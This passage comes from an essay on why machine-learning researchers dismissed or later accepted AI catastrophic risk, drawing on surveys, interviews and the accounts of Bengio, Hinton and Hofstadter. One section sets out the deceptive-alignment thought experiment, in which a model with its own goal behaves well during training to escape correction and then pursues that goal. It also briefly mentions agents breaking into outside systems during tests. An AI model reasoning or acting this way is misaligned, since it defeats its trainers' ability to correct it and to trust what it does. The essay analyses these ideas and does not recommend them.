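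Severin Field's 2025 survey also measured what experts knew. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Only 21% of these experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which understates what respondents knew.)

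People can understand an idea without knowing what specialists call it. In the same survey, 43% of experts were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", the textbook name for training a system to make as few errors as possible on its data, although most of them surely do this all the time. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is a better measure of whether someone has read the literature on AI risk than of whether they have ever thought about the problem.

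Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People in one, which he called "AI as a controllable tool", tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected future systems to have drives for self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

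These clusters are sets of opinions that tend to go together, but they don't divide the experts into two distinct camps. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned, and 43% thought the risks were overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts held both opinions. Someone could reasonably hold both if they thought the danger was real but smaller than its publicists claim.

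Experts who knew the literature were less likely to see AI as a mere tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

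Even this weak relationship partly reflects who was in the sample. Field recruited some safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and they made up about 9% of respondents. Their work is about catastrophe, so they can be expected to know the vocabulary. If most of them knew instrumental convergence, they would make up about a third of the respondents who did. Calculating the correlation without them would better test whether ordinary machine-learning researchers worry more when they know more.

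### Does reading make people worry?

Field suggested that scepticism might come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. But the correlation between familiarity and concern could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Or both could result from expecting general AI to arrive, which Gates found was close to a prerequisite for concern about it. A researcher who thinks it will arrive in 2040 has more reason to read about its dangers, and to fear them, than one who thinks it impossible.

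*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports a similar pattern in ESPAI's 2022 data. Researchers who had thought more about human-level AI or its effects on society were more likely to take the existential risk seriously and to want more safety research. The data were collected at one point in time, so they cannot show whether thinking about the subject made people more concerned or the reverse.

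A small experiment in Field's survey avoided this problem by randomly assigning each participant one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention human-level AI or extinction. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have raised concern more than the article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance, and the four passages had similar effects.

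Field took this as a sign that the experts held settled worldviews. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, too little time to expect a researcher to abandon a long-held view. Some participants' comments fit the cultural explanation better than the ignorance explanation. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that anyone with a scientific brain knows better than to extrapolate from a set of data points.

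Gates's long conversations seem to have had more effect. Of the 82 researchers who replied to a follow-up message five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Those who had rejected the broader argument were more likely to report a lasting effect. But the researchers were not asked which way their beliefs had moved, and there was no comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else. The new actions are also hard to interpret, because none of the people who reported them had told Gates they were interested in working on alignment.

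Most researchers did not know the literature, and about half of the newcomers whom Gates interviewed accepted its central argument within an hour, so ignorance is a good explanation of why researchers paid the risk little attention. It does not explain well why prominent people who had met the arguments, such as Rodney Brooks, who had written replies to them, confidently rejected them. Reading the arguments did not always persuade people right away either, since Yoshua Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* years before he changed his mind.

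Researchers who accepted both of Gates's arguments had, on average, a higher h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written. Sympathy for the arguments was also more common at higher-ranked universities. The university comparison included only 67 people, so this is modest evidence against the idea that technical skill leads people to see flaws in the arguments.

### In defence of the culture

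Researchers who distrusted long arguments about unbuilt machines had good reason to, because each step in such an argument can look plausible while the whole is unlikely. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. Steinhardt, in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, accepted that complex stories about the future "are almost always wrong".

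He did not find this very reassuring, because a different story could end just as badly. If there were ten routes to catastrophe, at most one of which could happen, and each had a 2% chance, a sceptic could truthfully call every one unlikely, but the total risk would be 20%. To dismiss the risk as a whole, a researcher needs a reason that applies to all the routes, such as a good argument that people will always be able to correct a system's mistakes.

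Hendrycks and Woodside both want more safety research, but they make a point in the empirical culture's favour. They find it very hard to imagine that anyone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could have invented a technique that would still be useful in 2022, because deep learning made so many older methods obsolete. But they argue that such a person could still have created useful datasets or trained safety researchers, since people and institutions outlast methods. More professors working on safety in 2009 would have meant many more in 2022.

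The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the field's standards to probability estimates of the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that anyone who offers a probability must be able to justify it to a sceptic. An insurer can do so by counting past accidents among similar drivers, and a physicist can calculate from a tested theory. Nobody can do either for extinction by AI, because it has no past cases and no theory describes it, so only personal judgement remains. Forecasters also have no record of predicting such events to point to. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "pseudo-quantification" for the result, in which speculation gains authority because it is expressed as a number.

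Ezra Karger's experiment, in which changing the form of the question sharply lowered people's estimates, strongly supports them. But their argument counts equally against 5% and against very low estimates, such as Hayes's zero or Nils Nilsson's 0.01%. A government that takes no precautions has also acted on a judgement of how likely the danger is, and that judgement is harder to criticise when nobody has written it down.

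Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments must set priorities and spend little time worrying about an alien invasion. Russell's answer to Andrew Ng's joke about Mars applies here too, since companies are working to build advanced AI and nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act.

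### When an experiment comes too late

The main reply to this empirical culture is that the question of catastrophe risk can't be settled by experiment. Researchers can use a benchmark to find out which of two image classifiers is better because a wrong answer does no harm, but nobody can safely build a machine able to overpower humanity to see whether it does.

Testing a system before release may not help if the system can recognise a test. Steinhardt describes a thought experiment known as deceptive alignment, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a model has acquired a goal that differs from its trainers' and, by its own measure, scores one point each time it acts on that goal. Training lasts 100 steps, and the model then runs for 10,000 steps without correction. If it acts on its own goal at the first step, it scores one point, and its trainers then alter it so that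 it no longer pursues that goal. If it does what they want for all 100 steps, it scores nothing during training but keeps its goal and can score 10,000 points afterwards. A model that planned far enough ahead would therefore do what its trainers wanted until training ended.

This kind of hypothesis looks suspicious to an empirically minded researcher, because it predicts good behaviour in training whether the model is safe or dangerous. Steinhardt thought it "pretty crazy and implausible" when he first heard it. He later realised that his reaction depended on models not yet having abilities such as planning far ahead, which they might gain without anyone designing them in.

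He still had some doubts. He did not see why training would give a model a separate goal, and he thought a model would probably learn what its trainers reward well before it was clever enough to deceive them. He concluded that the story was unlikely to come true as told, but that something like it might. The story also changed his research priorities. He became more interested in examining what happens inside a model, because checking its outputs would not reveal whether it had a separate goal.

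Enrico Fermi's first reactor shows how a researcher can handle a danger that gives little outward warning. In Chicago in 1942, his team built a pile of uranium and graphite layer by layer. The pile would do nothing at 56 layers, but at 57 the reaction would sustain itself, and according to Steinhardt an unsupervised pile of that height would have killed everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew from theory and careful measurements roughly where the threshold lay, and he had cadmium rods ready to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. He could therefore cross the threshold by a small margin, run the reactor at half a watt for a few minutes and shut it down.

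Fermi measured constantly, so his example does not support pure speculation, but it does not support waiting for a visible failure either, because the first one could have been fatal. Steinhardt argues that AI researchers have no equivalent of Fermi's theory, measurements or control rods, and that they should use thought experiments to decide what to measure. Krueger's claim that no safe experiment can settle the question is true of whether a very powerful system would kill everyone, but researchers can still study smaller versions of the problem, such as whether a model cheats more as it becomes more capable or as its supervisors have less time to check its work.

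By 2026 researchers also had real incidents to examine, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. In 2015 they had little besides the arguments and some toy examples, so a sceptic could fairly ask for better evidence before believing that advanced AI would be dangerous. But there was no experimental evidence that it would be safe either, and a consistent empiricist would have asked for that too.

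## The same explanations turned on those who worry

People who think the risk is exaggerated have theories about why others believe in it. Some say that people benefit from raising the alarm, or that AI companies profit from it. Others say that a worried community attracts worried people and accumulates one-sided arguments, or that deep-learning researchers overrate their own technology. These theories need the same independent evidence as theories about why researchers dismiss the risk. A theory that starts by assuming the danger is imaginary fails, even if its psychology is plausible.

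### Rewards for sounding the alarm

Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, listed the motives for alarm in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in his newsletter, The Batch. In his account, companies that train large models want governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs attract investors by hinting that a technology able to destroy the world must be valuable. Legislators can pose as saviours, and some businesses hope to sell help complying with new safety rules. Ng also described how people become more extreme without planning to. They make a mild warning, receive attention and praise, make a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

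Ng's evidence for this gradual process is that he has seen it happen. The letter's subheading is about why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", so Ng assumes they are wrong and looks for the cause, as C. S. Lewis's Bulverist does. He partly conceded the point, writing that anyone's motives are hard to guess, that he usually argues about policies instead, and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight".

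A researcher could test whether praise and a wish for consistency harden people's views by tracking what particular people said over the years and what they gained by it. A fair test would include sceptics, since the same pressures could harden their views too. Ng, for example, had been mocking the worry since 2015 and had built a business teaching courses on AI.

### What AI companies gain from fear

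Suspicion of the companies grew in September 2026, when Anthropic insiders warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. Scott Alexander sorted the accusations into three kinds in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some critics say the companies call their products deadly to advertise how powerful they are. Others say the companies want to distract the public from harm AI already does. The most popular accusation is that the companies want rules that let only a few large, well-connected companies build AI.

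Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the first two accusations. Investors' reactions give some evidence on whether alarm is good for business. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Peck quoted an S&P analyst who said that the end of civilisation doesn't really come up in meetings. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help sales, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. Some investors feared that the talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in the companies. These are only a few opinions, but they suggest that the warnings do the companies little harm, which makes the motive believable.

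Researchers who take extinction seriously don't seem to neglect nearer harms, as we would expect if talk of extinction distracted people. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet of the eleven scenarios respondents were asked about, the spread of false information caused the most concern, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The survey doesn't show whether talk of extinction displaces coverage of nearer harms in newspapers, where space is limited.

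In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report on safety. If such rules protected big companies from small ones, the other big companies should have wanted them too.

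Alexander considered all three accusations clearly false, partly because experts with no company to promote are just as worried. More than half of the 1,580 researchers in ESPAI's 2024 round, most of them academics, put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Some people also gave up money or position to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

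Alexander also argued that company leaders expressed the worry before they had companies. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated strategy for dealing with the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast host that he feared companies would race one another and neglect safety.

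Anyone can check these facts without deciding whether the risk is real. They are strong evidence against the charge that the leaders invented the worry to sell a product. Similar evidence counted against the theory that researchers dismissed the risk for money, since Claude Shannon had set it aside long before there was much money to protect.

Money may still affect how loudly the leaders speak. Serazio (2026), who studies media, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Alexander's evidence cannot refute this, because Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. Serazio's claim may explain why a warning spreads and attracts investment, but it gives no reason to think that the people who issue it are mistaken.

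Other critics look at what the companies do. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, noted that Amodei had called for slower AI development while Anthropic gave no substantive sign of holding back its own models. This is weak evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his warnings, because an executive who did believe them might act the same way if he expected less careful rivals to carry on.

The early date Alexander points to rules out a commercial motive for Amodei's worry, but Amodei could still have picked up a mistaken belief from the people around him. His partners in the 2013 debate belonged to the small community that had developed the argument for catastrophe. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander writes that until about 2023 this community thought a global pause unlikely and prepared for a plan that depended on persuading AI companies to share its concerns and keeping those companies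 in the lead. If company leaders learned to worry from the community, their agreement adds little independent support for its argument.

### Who stays for the whole argument

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% and thought something had gone wrong among people he knew who considered it nearly certain. His main explanation was that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments that advanced AI was dangerous, while no community had put as much effort into counterarguments. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. A fellow forecaster compared the imbalance to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to spend years refuting it, so the best sceptical case may never be written.

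Sempere also pointed to a filtering effect among listeners. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people start to hear the case for catastrophe in five stages, and at each stage 40% of those still listening reject a step and leave. Only 78 reach the end, all of them convinced. They will notice that nearly everyone who knows the whole case believes it, and that most people who heard any given step accepted it, so each sceptic's objection will look eccentric to them. Yet 922 of the 1,000 rejected the case, and this could happen whether or not the case was sound.

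There is independent evidence that audiences for AI risk are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people at a public lecture event at Harvard. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk was already between 40% and 60%, about ten times the usual median in Grace's surveys of researchers. Afterwards it was between 60% and 80%.

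Specialists are also more worried than skilled outsiders. Grace and colleagues cite Ezra Karger's study, which asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general (a group of only 15 people), 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. This pattern could arise because worried people choose to study the danger, or because people who study it learn that it is serious.

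Separating selection from knowledge would require presenting the whole case to people who had not chosen to hear it. Vael Gates's interviews with conference authors came fairly close. About half of the newcomers accepted the central argument, which suggests that it doesn't persuade only people who are unusually drawn to it. But the short warnings that Field assigned at random hardly changed anyone's mind.

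Sempere's complaint that nobody works on the opposing case is less true than it was. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu set out to answer the AI safety community at length, and complained that the community had no standard argument or single text to respond to. However, they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company they had founded, and it opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. People with a commercial stake may be among the few sceptics willing to spend so much time on the subject. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published earlier in 2025, Swoboda and colleagues had found little rigorous work on scepticism about existential risk, despite extensive media coverage.

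### Researchers whom events proved right

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, from about 2022, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a theory about deep-learning researchers in general. Neural-network researchers were told for decades what their programs could never do, and then proved the sceptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many therefore assume any new sceptic is an uninformed outsider who will soon be proved wrong too. They add that the field treats all learning problems as alike, so researchers who have succeeded at recognising images expect to succeed at predicting crime.

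Narayanan and Kapoor had independent evidence for some of this. Self-driving cars had not arrived when researchers said they would, and complicated models were barely better than simple statistics at predicting what would happen in people's lives. But they also criticised the belief that researchers could reach general AI by running existing kinds of neural network on more hardware. AI systems have since learned to write long programs and solve very hard mathematical problems, so the researchers' confidence looks much better founded than it did in 2022.

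Overconfidence about what AI can do would make people expect powerful systems too soon, but it would not explain why they expect those systems to be dangerous. Only a year or so earlier, Samuel Bowman had accused language researchers of the opposite fault, understating what their systems could do. Being proved right does not by itself explain the worry either, since events vindicated Yann LeCun as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and LeCun ridicules it. Contempt for uninformed outsiders could even lead researchers to dismiss the risk, since many of the people who first warned about it were outsiders.

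More broadly, Grba attributes the field's long history of bold claims to opportunism and the vagueness of its basic assumptions. Vague assumptions make confident denials just as easy as bold claims. Rodney Brooks relied on them as much as his opponents did when he ruled out malevolent AI for hundreds of years to come.

### Which biases cancel out

Explaining away only one side's testimony can greatly change a person's conclusion. In the earlier example, someone who gave the risk a 20% chance of being real lowered this to about 8% after learning that experts dismissed it. Suppose a second, independent group of experts then warns of the risk, and had a 60% chance of doing so if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it is not. This warning is as strong a piece of evidence as the dismissal, so the estimate returns to 20%. A person who ignores only the dismissal ends up at 43%, and one who ignores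 only the warning ends up at 8%. A person who ignores both stays at 20%, the figure they reached by reading the arguments.

Money, wishful thinking and ignorance could bias either side. A company can make money by reassuring customers or by impressing investors. Researchers who love their work may not want to believe it is destructive, but other people may want to believe they are saving the world. In *three biases that made me believe in ai risk*, a writer trained in mathematics and computer science recalls being drawn to the subject by the promise of "cosmic significance". Many unworried researchers don't know the safety literature, while the most worried people in Field's small survey knew slightly less about machine-learning methods. An explanation that fits both sides equally well gives no reason to trust either, so one has to examine the arguments about AI.

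Some of the explanations for dismissal can't easily be turned on those who worry. Embarrassment after the AI winters and distrust of untested arguments could lead researchers to dismiss a real danger, but would hardly lead anyone to believe in an imaginary one. Much the same is true of the idea's strangeness, although vivid films might make some people overestimate the danger. These explanations are therefore still reasons to give the researchers' dismissal less weight, to the extent that the evidence supports them.

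Self-selection affects both sides, but probably the worried specialists more. Some students who fear AI may avoid or leave machine learning, but few people enter the field because they think the risk is zero, whereas people do take jobs in AI safety because they think it is high. Agreement among safety specialists is therefore weak evidence that the risk is high. Ordinary machine-learning researchers, though less self-selected, have thought about the question less. In 2023 only about 10% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought more gave higher probabilities to the worst outcomes.

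Going back to the arguments only partly solves the problem Sempere raised. The 20% in the example came from reading, and it may already be too high if worried people wrote most of what there is to read. Readers who judge arguments without considering who paid for them still can't weigh objections that nobody has developed. The forecaster who made the comparison with apologetics thought sceptics might have a much more competitive case if they had to spend years working on it.

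## What researchers who changed their minds say about why

Some researchers who once set the risk aside now take it seriously, and a few have described what held them back. They can at least say what happened and in what order, while a survey taken on a single date cannot show what changes a person's mind.

### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio gives the fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He began research in 1986 and spent most of his career looking for a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, that might explain intelligence. He gave little thought to harmful uses of his work because his results seemed far from human abilities. This began to change in the 2010s, as companies took up deep learning. Bengio worked on discrimination by AI systems and started discussions that led to the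 Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI development. He therefore accepted that AI could do harm, but mostly harm he thought laws could prevent.

In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication. He understood its argument about badly specified goals, but he had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

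Bengio's reasons were close to the premises of the no-error explanation. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought it would be hard to design safeguards for machines that did not yet exist. Sceptics sometimes make this point by asking whether anyone could have written safety rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers, and Bengio replies in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, "I used to think exactly like this".

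When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, however, its successes impressed him more. It had largely mastered language and could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better. Bengio thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients of deliberate reasoning, and he had spent two years on a method that might supply them. If larger models had already come this far without those ingredients, human-level AI might be close. He had previously expected it in 20 to 100 years, and he now expected it in 5 to 20, with 90% confidence.

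After that he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In an interview that autumn for Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he explained the change as "one plus one equals two": Russell's book had started to persuade him that control was a hard problem, and then his timeline shortened.

Expecting human-level AI sooner can raise a researcher's estimate of near-term risk without any new argument about the danger, as a calculation with partly invented numbers illustrates. If each of Bengio's ranges left a 5% chance of an earlier arrival and a 5% chance of a later one, his estimate of the chance that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years would have risen from 5% before ChatGPT to 95% afterwards. If he also always gave such AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, his estimate of the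 chance that it would arrive within 20 years and cause one would have risen from 0.5% to 9.5%.

### What he says he avoided

Bengio cites new evidence for his change of mind, but he also gives a psychological reason for not taking the risk seriously earlier. He writes that before 2023 he was "somehow looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes. He explains that most people want to think of themselves as good and their work as useful, so they brush painful thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Time in August 2023 that recognizing the risk was like believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

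He put this more strongly in an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, saying he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. He was working to make AI smarter, and "you want to feel good about your work". He added, "It's not money." He thought reason alone was too weak to overcome such a feeling in most people, and that his love for his children had given him a stronger feeling.

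In the 2023 essay, he presents his long timeline mainly as an honest belief based on what he saw in his laboratory, while in the 2026 interview he describes it as also a way to avoid the issue. If he held the belief partly because it was comfortable, his reasoning was less sound than the no-error explanation requires, even though many colleagues with the same evidence gave similar dates.

He wanted to feel good about his work both before and after November 2022, and he already had grown-up children by then, so neither self-image nor love for his children explains why he changed his mind when he did. The new factor that winter was the technology. Self-image could explain why he didn't look harder at the risk in 2019, and love for his family could explain why he acted once he had looked. His case therefore supports the no-error explanation for the change itself and the self-image explanation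 for some of the delay.

Bengio's case counts against the idea that researchers dismissed the risk only because they didn't know the arguments. People can know that an argument exists without having tested their own first reply to it. By 2023 Bengio had known about the worry for roughly a decade. He had supervised David Krueger's master's degree, and had read some of the safety literature and a book by the best-known computer scientist to argue that the risk is real. But he had not studied the subject closely. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he might have answered, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want."

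Part of Bengio's change may also be in how much risk he will tolerate. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong was unacceptable to him. The median researcher in the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave a higher figure than that and carried on as before. A researcher like that could come to agree with Bengio about what to do without raising their estimate.

Bengio also tries to explain why his colleagues dismissed the risk. Like Krueger, he points to the field's reliance on experiments, and he adds that judging this risk takes a kind of reasoning more familiar to social scientists. Their accounts are not independent, since Krueger was his student and Bengio thanks him at the end of the essay. Bengio's own history is better evidence for the explanation. He did not change course in 2019 in response to Russell's argument, but he did within months of ChatGPT's release. Even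 then, he learned from ChatGPT only that AI was advancing quickly, and he still had to rely on argument for the claim that people might lose control of it.

Bengio has also spoken about social pressure, and discussed taboos among AI researchers in an October 2023 interview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he says that many people were worried but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". He told Obsolete, laughing, that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had been about 0.1% and was now perhaps 5%. Paying attention is not the same as being worried, but the confidential surveys suggest that even someone at the centre of the field could underestimate how many colleagues shared the concern.

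### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he was leaving because of his age (he was 75) and because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. The Decoder quotes him as having expected AI to become smarter than people in "30 to 50 years or even longer". Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* gave his new estimate as 5 to 20 years.

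New AI abilities were part of the reason Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes his reaction when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. But Hinton has given at least as much weight to an argument about hardware. Many copies of one model can run on different computers, learn from different data, and then pool what they have learned by exchanging the strengths of the connections in their networks. People have to put their knowledge into sentences, and a listener learns only a little from each one.

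Bengio, who adopted this argument from Hinton, puts the rate of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to recite a model with a trillion connections stored at 16 bits each. The figure exaggerates the advantage because much of the recital would be useless to a listener, but the difference in speed is real.

This part of Hinton's account fits the no-error explanation less well than his surprise at the joke does. Engineers had been training copies of the same network in parallel for years, so he could have drawn his conclusion earlier. He admits to being slow. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he says that other people had recognised 20 years before that AI might become smarter than us, but that neural networks were then so poor at vision and language that worrying about it seemed silly. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview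 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says he wishes he had been concerned sooner, but he had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off and that "we could worry about it later".

According to the London Review of Books article *T for Transformer*, when asked about the social consequences of his work, Hinton once said that he would have done it anyway because the joy of discovery was too sweet. The article's writer took his answer as a mild rebuke to anyone who relies on individual scientists to protect society. Hinton doesn't describe the painful conflict that Bengio does. If he meant what he said, he had less need than Bengio to believe that his work was harmless, because he would have carried on regardless.

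Fear of ridicule is also unlikely to explain his earlier lack of concern. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that as a graduate student in the 1970s he argued almost constantly with his supervisor, who wanted him to give up neural networks. Most of his fellow students thought he was wasting his time. He told the Nobel Prize interviewer that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say".

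His job may have limited what he said in public. Smithsonian magazine reports that he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without it reflecting on the company. A year later, he told the University of Edinburgh interviewer that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to give a warning. This later account makes his resignation weaker evidence of a personal sacrifice.

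### Douglas Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He had been an energetic critic of deep learning and had not built his career on it. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) reproduces part of a podcast interview in which he described his fears. He first met computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. He saw no reason why such machines couldn't in principle rival people, but he thought it would take hundreds of years, so he wasn't worried.

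His confidence weakened over about two decades, as programs beat the best players at chess and then Go, and others learned to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. By 2023 part of him expected AI to overtake people within 5 years, part of him said 20, and part of him had no idea. He thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, but he spoke more about people becoming as insignificant beside it as cockroaches are beside us.

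Hofstadter explained quite precisely what changed his view of chatbots when he spoke to Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, the podcast episode those excerpts come from. In the mid-1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random, and he concluded that the words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he argued that symbols acquire meaning when they do track something in a consistent way. He now thinks that much of what chatbots produce meets this standard. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1, but he noted that such nonsense was becoming rarer. Because he set the standard decades before he applied it to chatbots, his account is good evidence that he responded to new results.

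Hofstadter's account also helps in judging Bengio's. Hofstadter had no need to feel good about building neural networks, yet he placed human-level AI even further away than Bengio did, so a long timeline in those years did not have to come from the wish that Bengio confesses to. Hofstadter may have had a different wish, that machines would stay behind, because he says that recent progress makes him feel "diminished" and makes the human mind seem less mysterious than he had imagined.

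According to the post that publicised the 2023 interview, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so his change of mind was less sudden than it looked. Many people knew him only as a critic of deep learning and had cited his public attacks on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's earlier language models.

### What the accounts have in common

| | Bengio | Hinton | Hofstadter |
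|---|---|---|---|
| **New timeline** | From 20–100 years to 5–20 | From 30–50 years or more to 5–20 | From hundreds of years to perhaps 5 or 20 |
| **New capabilities** | Language and reasoning in ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Language models, including one that explained a joke | Chess, Go and translation, then chatbots |
| **New arguments** | Knew the main argument by 2019; studied control more closely in 2023 | Digital copies can share what they learn | None about danger |
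| **Emotional resistance** | Strong, by his own account | None described | Distress at the change, but no earlier avoidance described |
| **Social permission** | Says that others feared judgement | Wanted to speak without involving Google | Gives no such reason; voiced his fears in private for years |

The new systems made human-level AI seem close to these men, and the danger then seemed worth thinking about. None of them says that a new argument about why AI would be dangerous first changed his mind. Bart Selman had noticed a milder form of this shift about a decade earlier.

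Their accounts are a poor test of career pressure because all three had been famous for decades and had less to lose from mockery than a doctoral student or a young engineer. The researchers whom Severin Field and his colleagues interviewed in 2025 were mostly less famous, and their remarks suggest that both evidence and pressure mattered.

### How far to trust them

People are often wrong about the causes of their own choices. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings arranged in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

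A researcher's account of changing their mind is therefore more reliable about events than about causes. Bengio probably remembers correctly that he read Russell's book years before he changed his mind. He is much less able to tell whether self-image delayed him, and he admits that biases probably still affect his thinking. His denial that money influenced him is also a claim about causes, and it is weaker evidence than Time's report that he stayed at a university while many of his peers took higher salaries in industry.

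Details also change from one telling to another. Bengio gives his new range with 90% confidence in the essay but calls the same range a 95% interval in the FAQ. Time describes his response to ChatGPT as "visceral", whereas in the essay he first looks for mistakes and grows concerned over several months. These differences are small, and he could have felt both things. The change from "looking the other way" in 2023 to "hiding" in 2026 is larger. He may have gained deeper insight, or the story may have become neater with repetition.

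Old statements can help check researchers' later accounts of their views. Wiblin reminded Bengio that in 2019 he had apparently called fears about AI "ridiculous" in *The New York Times*. Wiblin had at first misremembered the remark as "completely delusional". Bengio thought he had been talking about the Terminator scenario, with its time travel, but agreed that he had also been putting the real risk too far in the future.

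Bengio's admission that he looked away deserves some extra trust because it makes him look bad. But a convert loses little by criticising a former self, and the admission implies that colleagues who still disagree may be looking away too. Wiblin doubted that explaining opponents' views this way would persuade them, saying it frustrates him when people put his own worries down to reading too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that it was necessary to answer opponents' arguments one by one.

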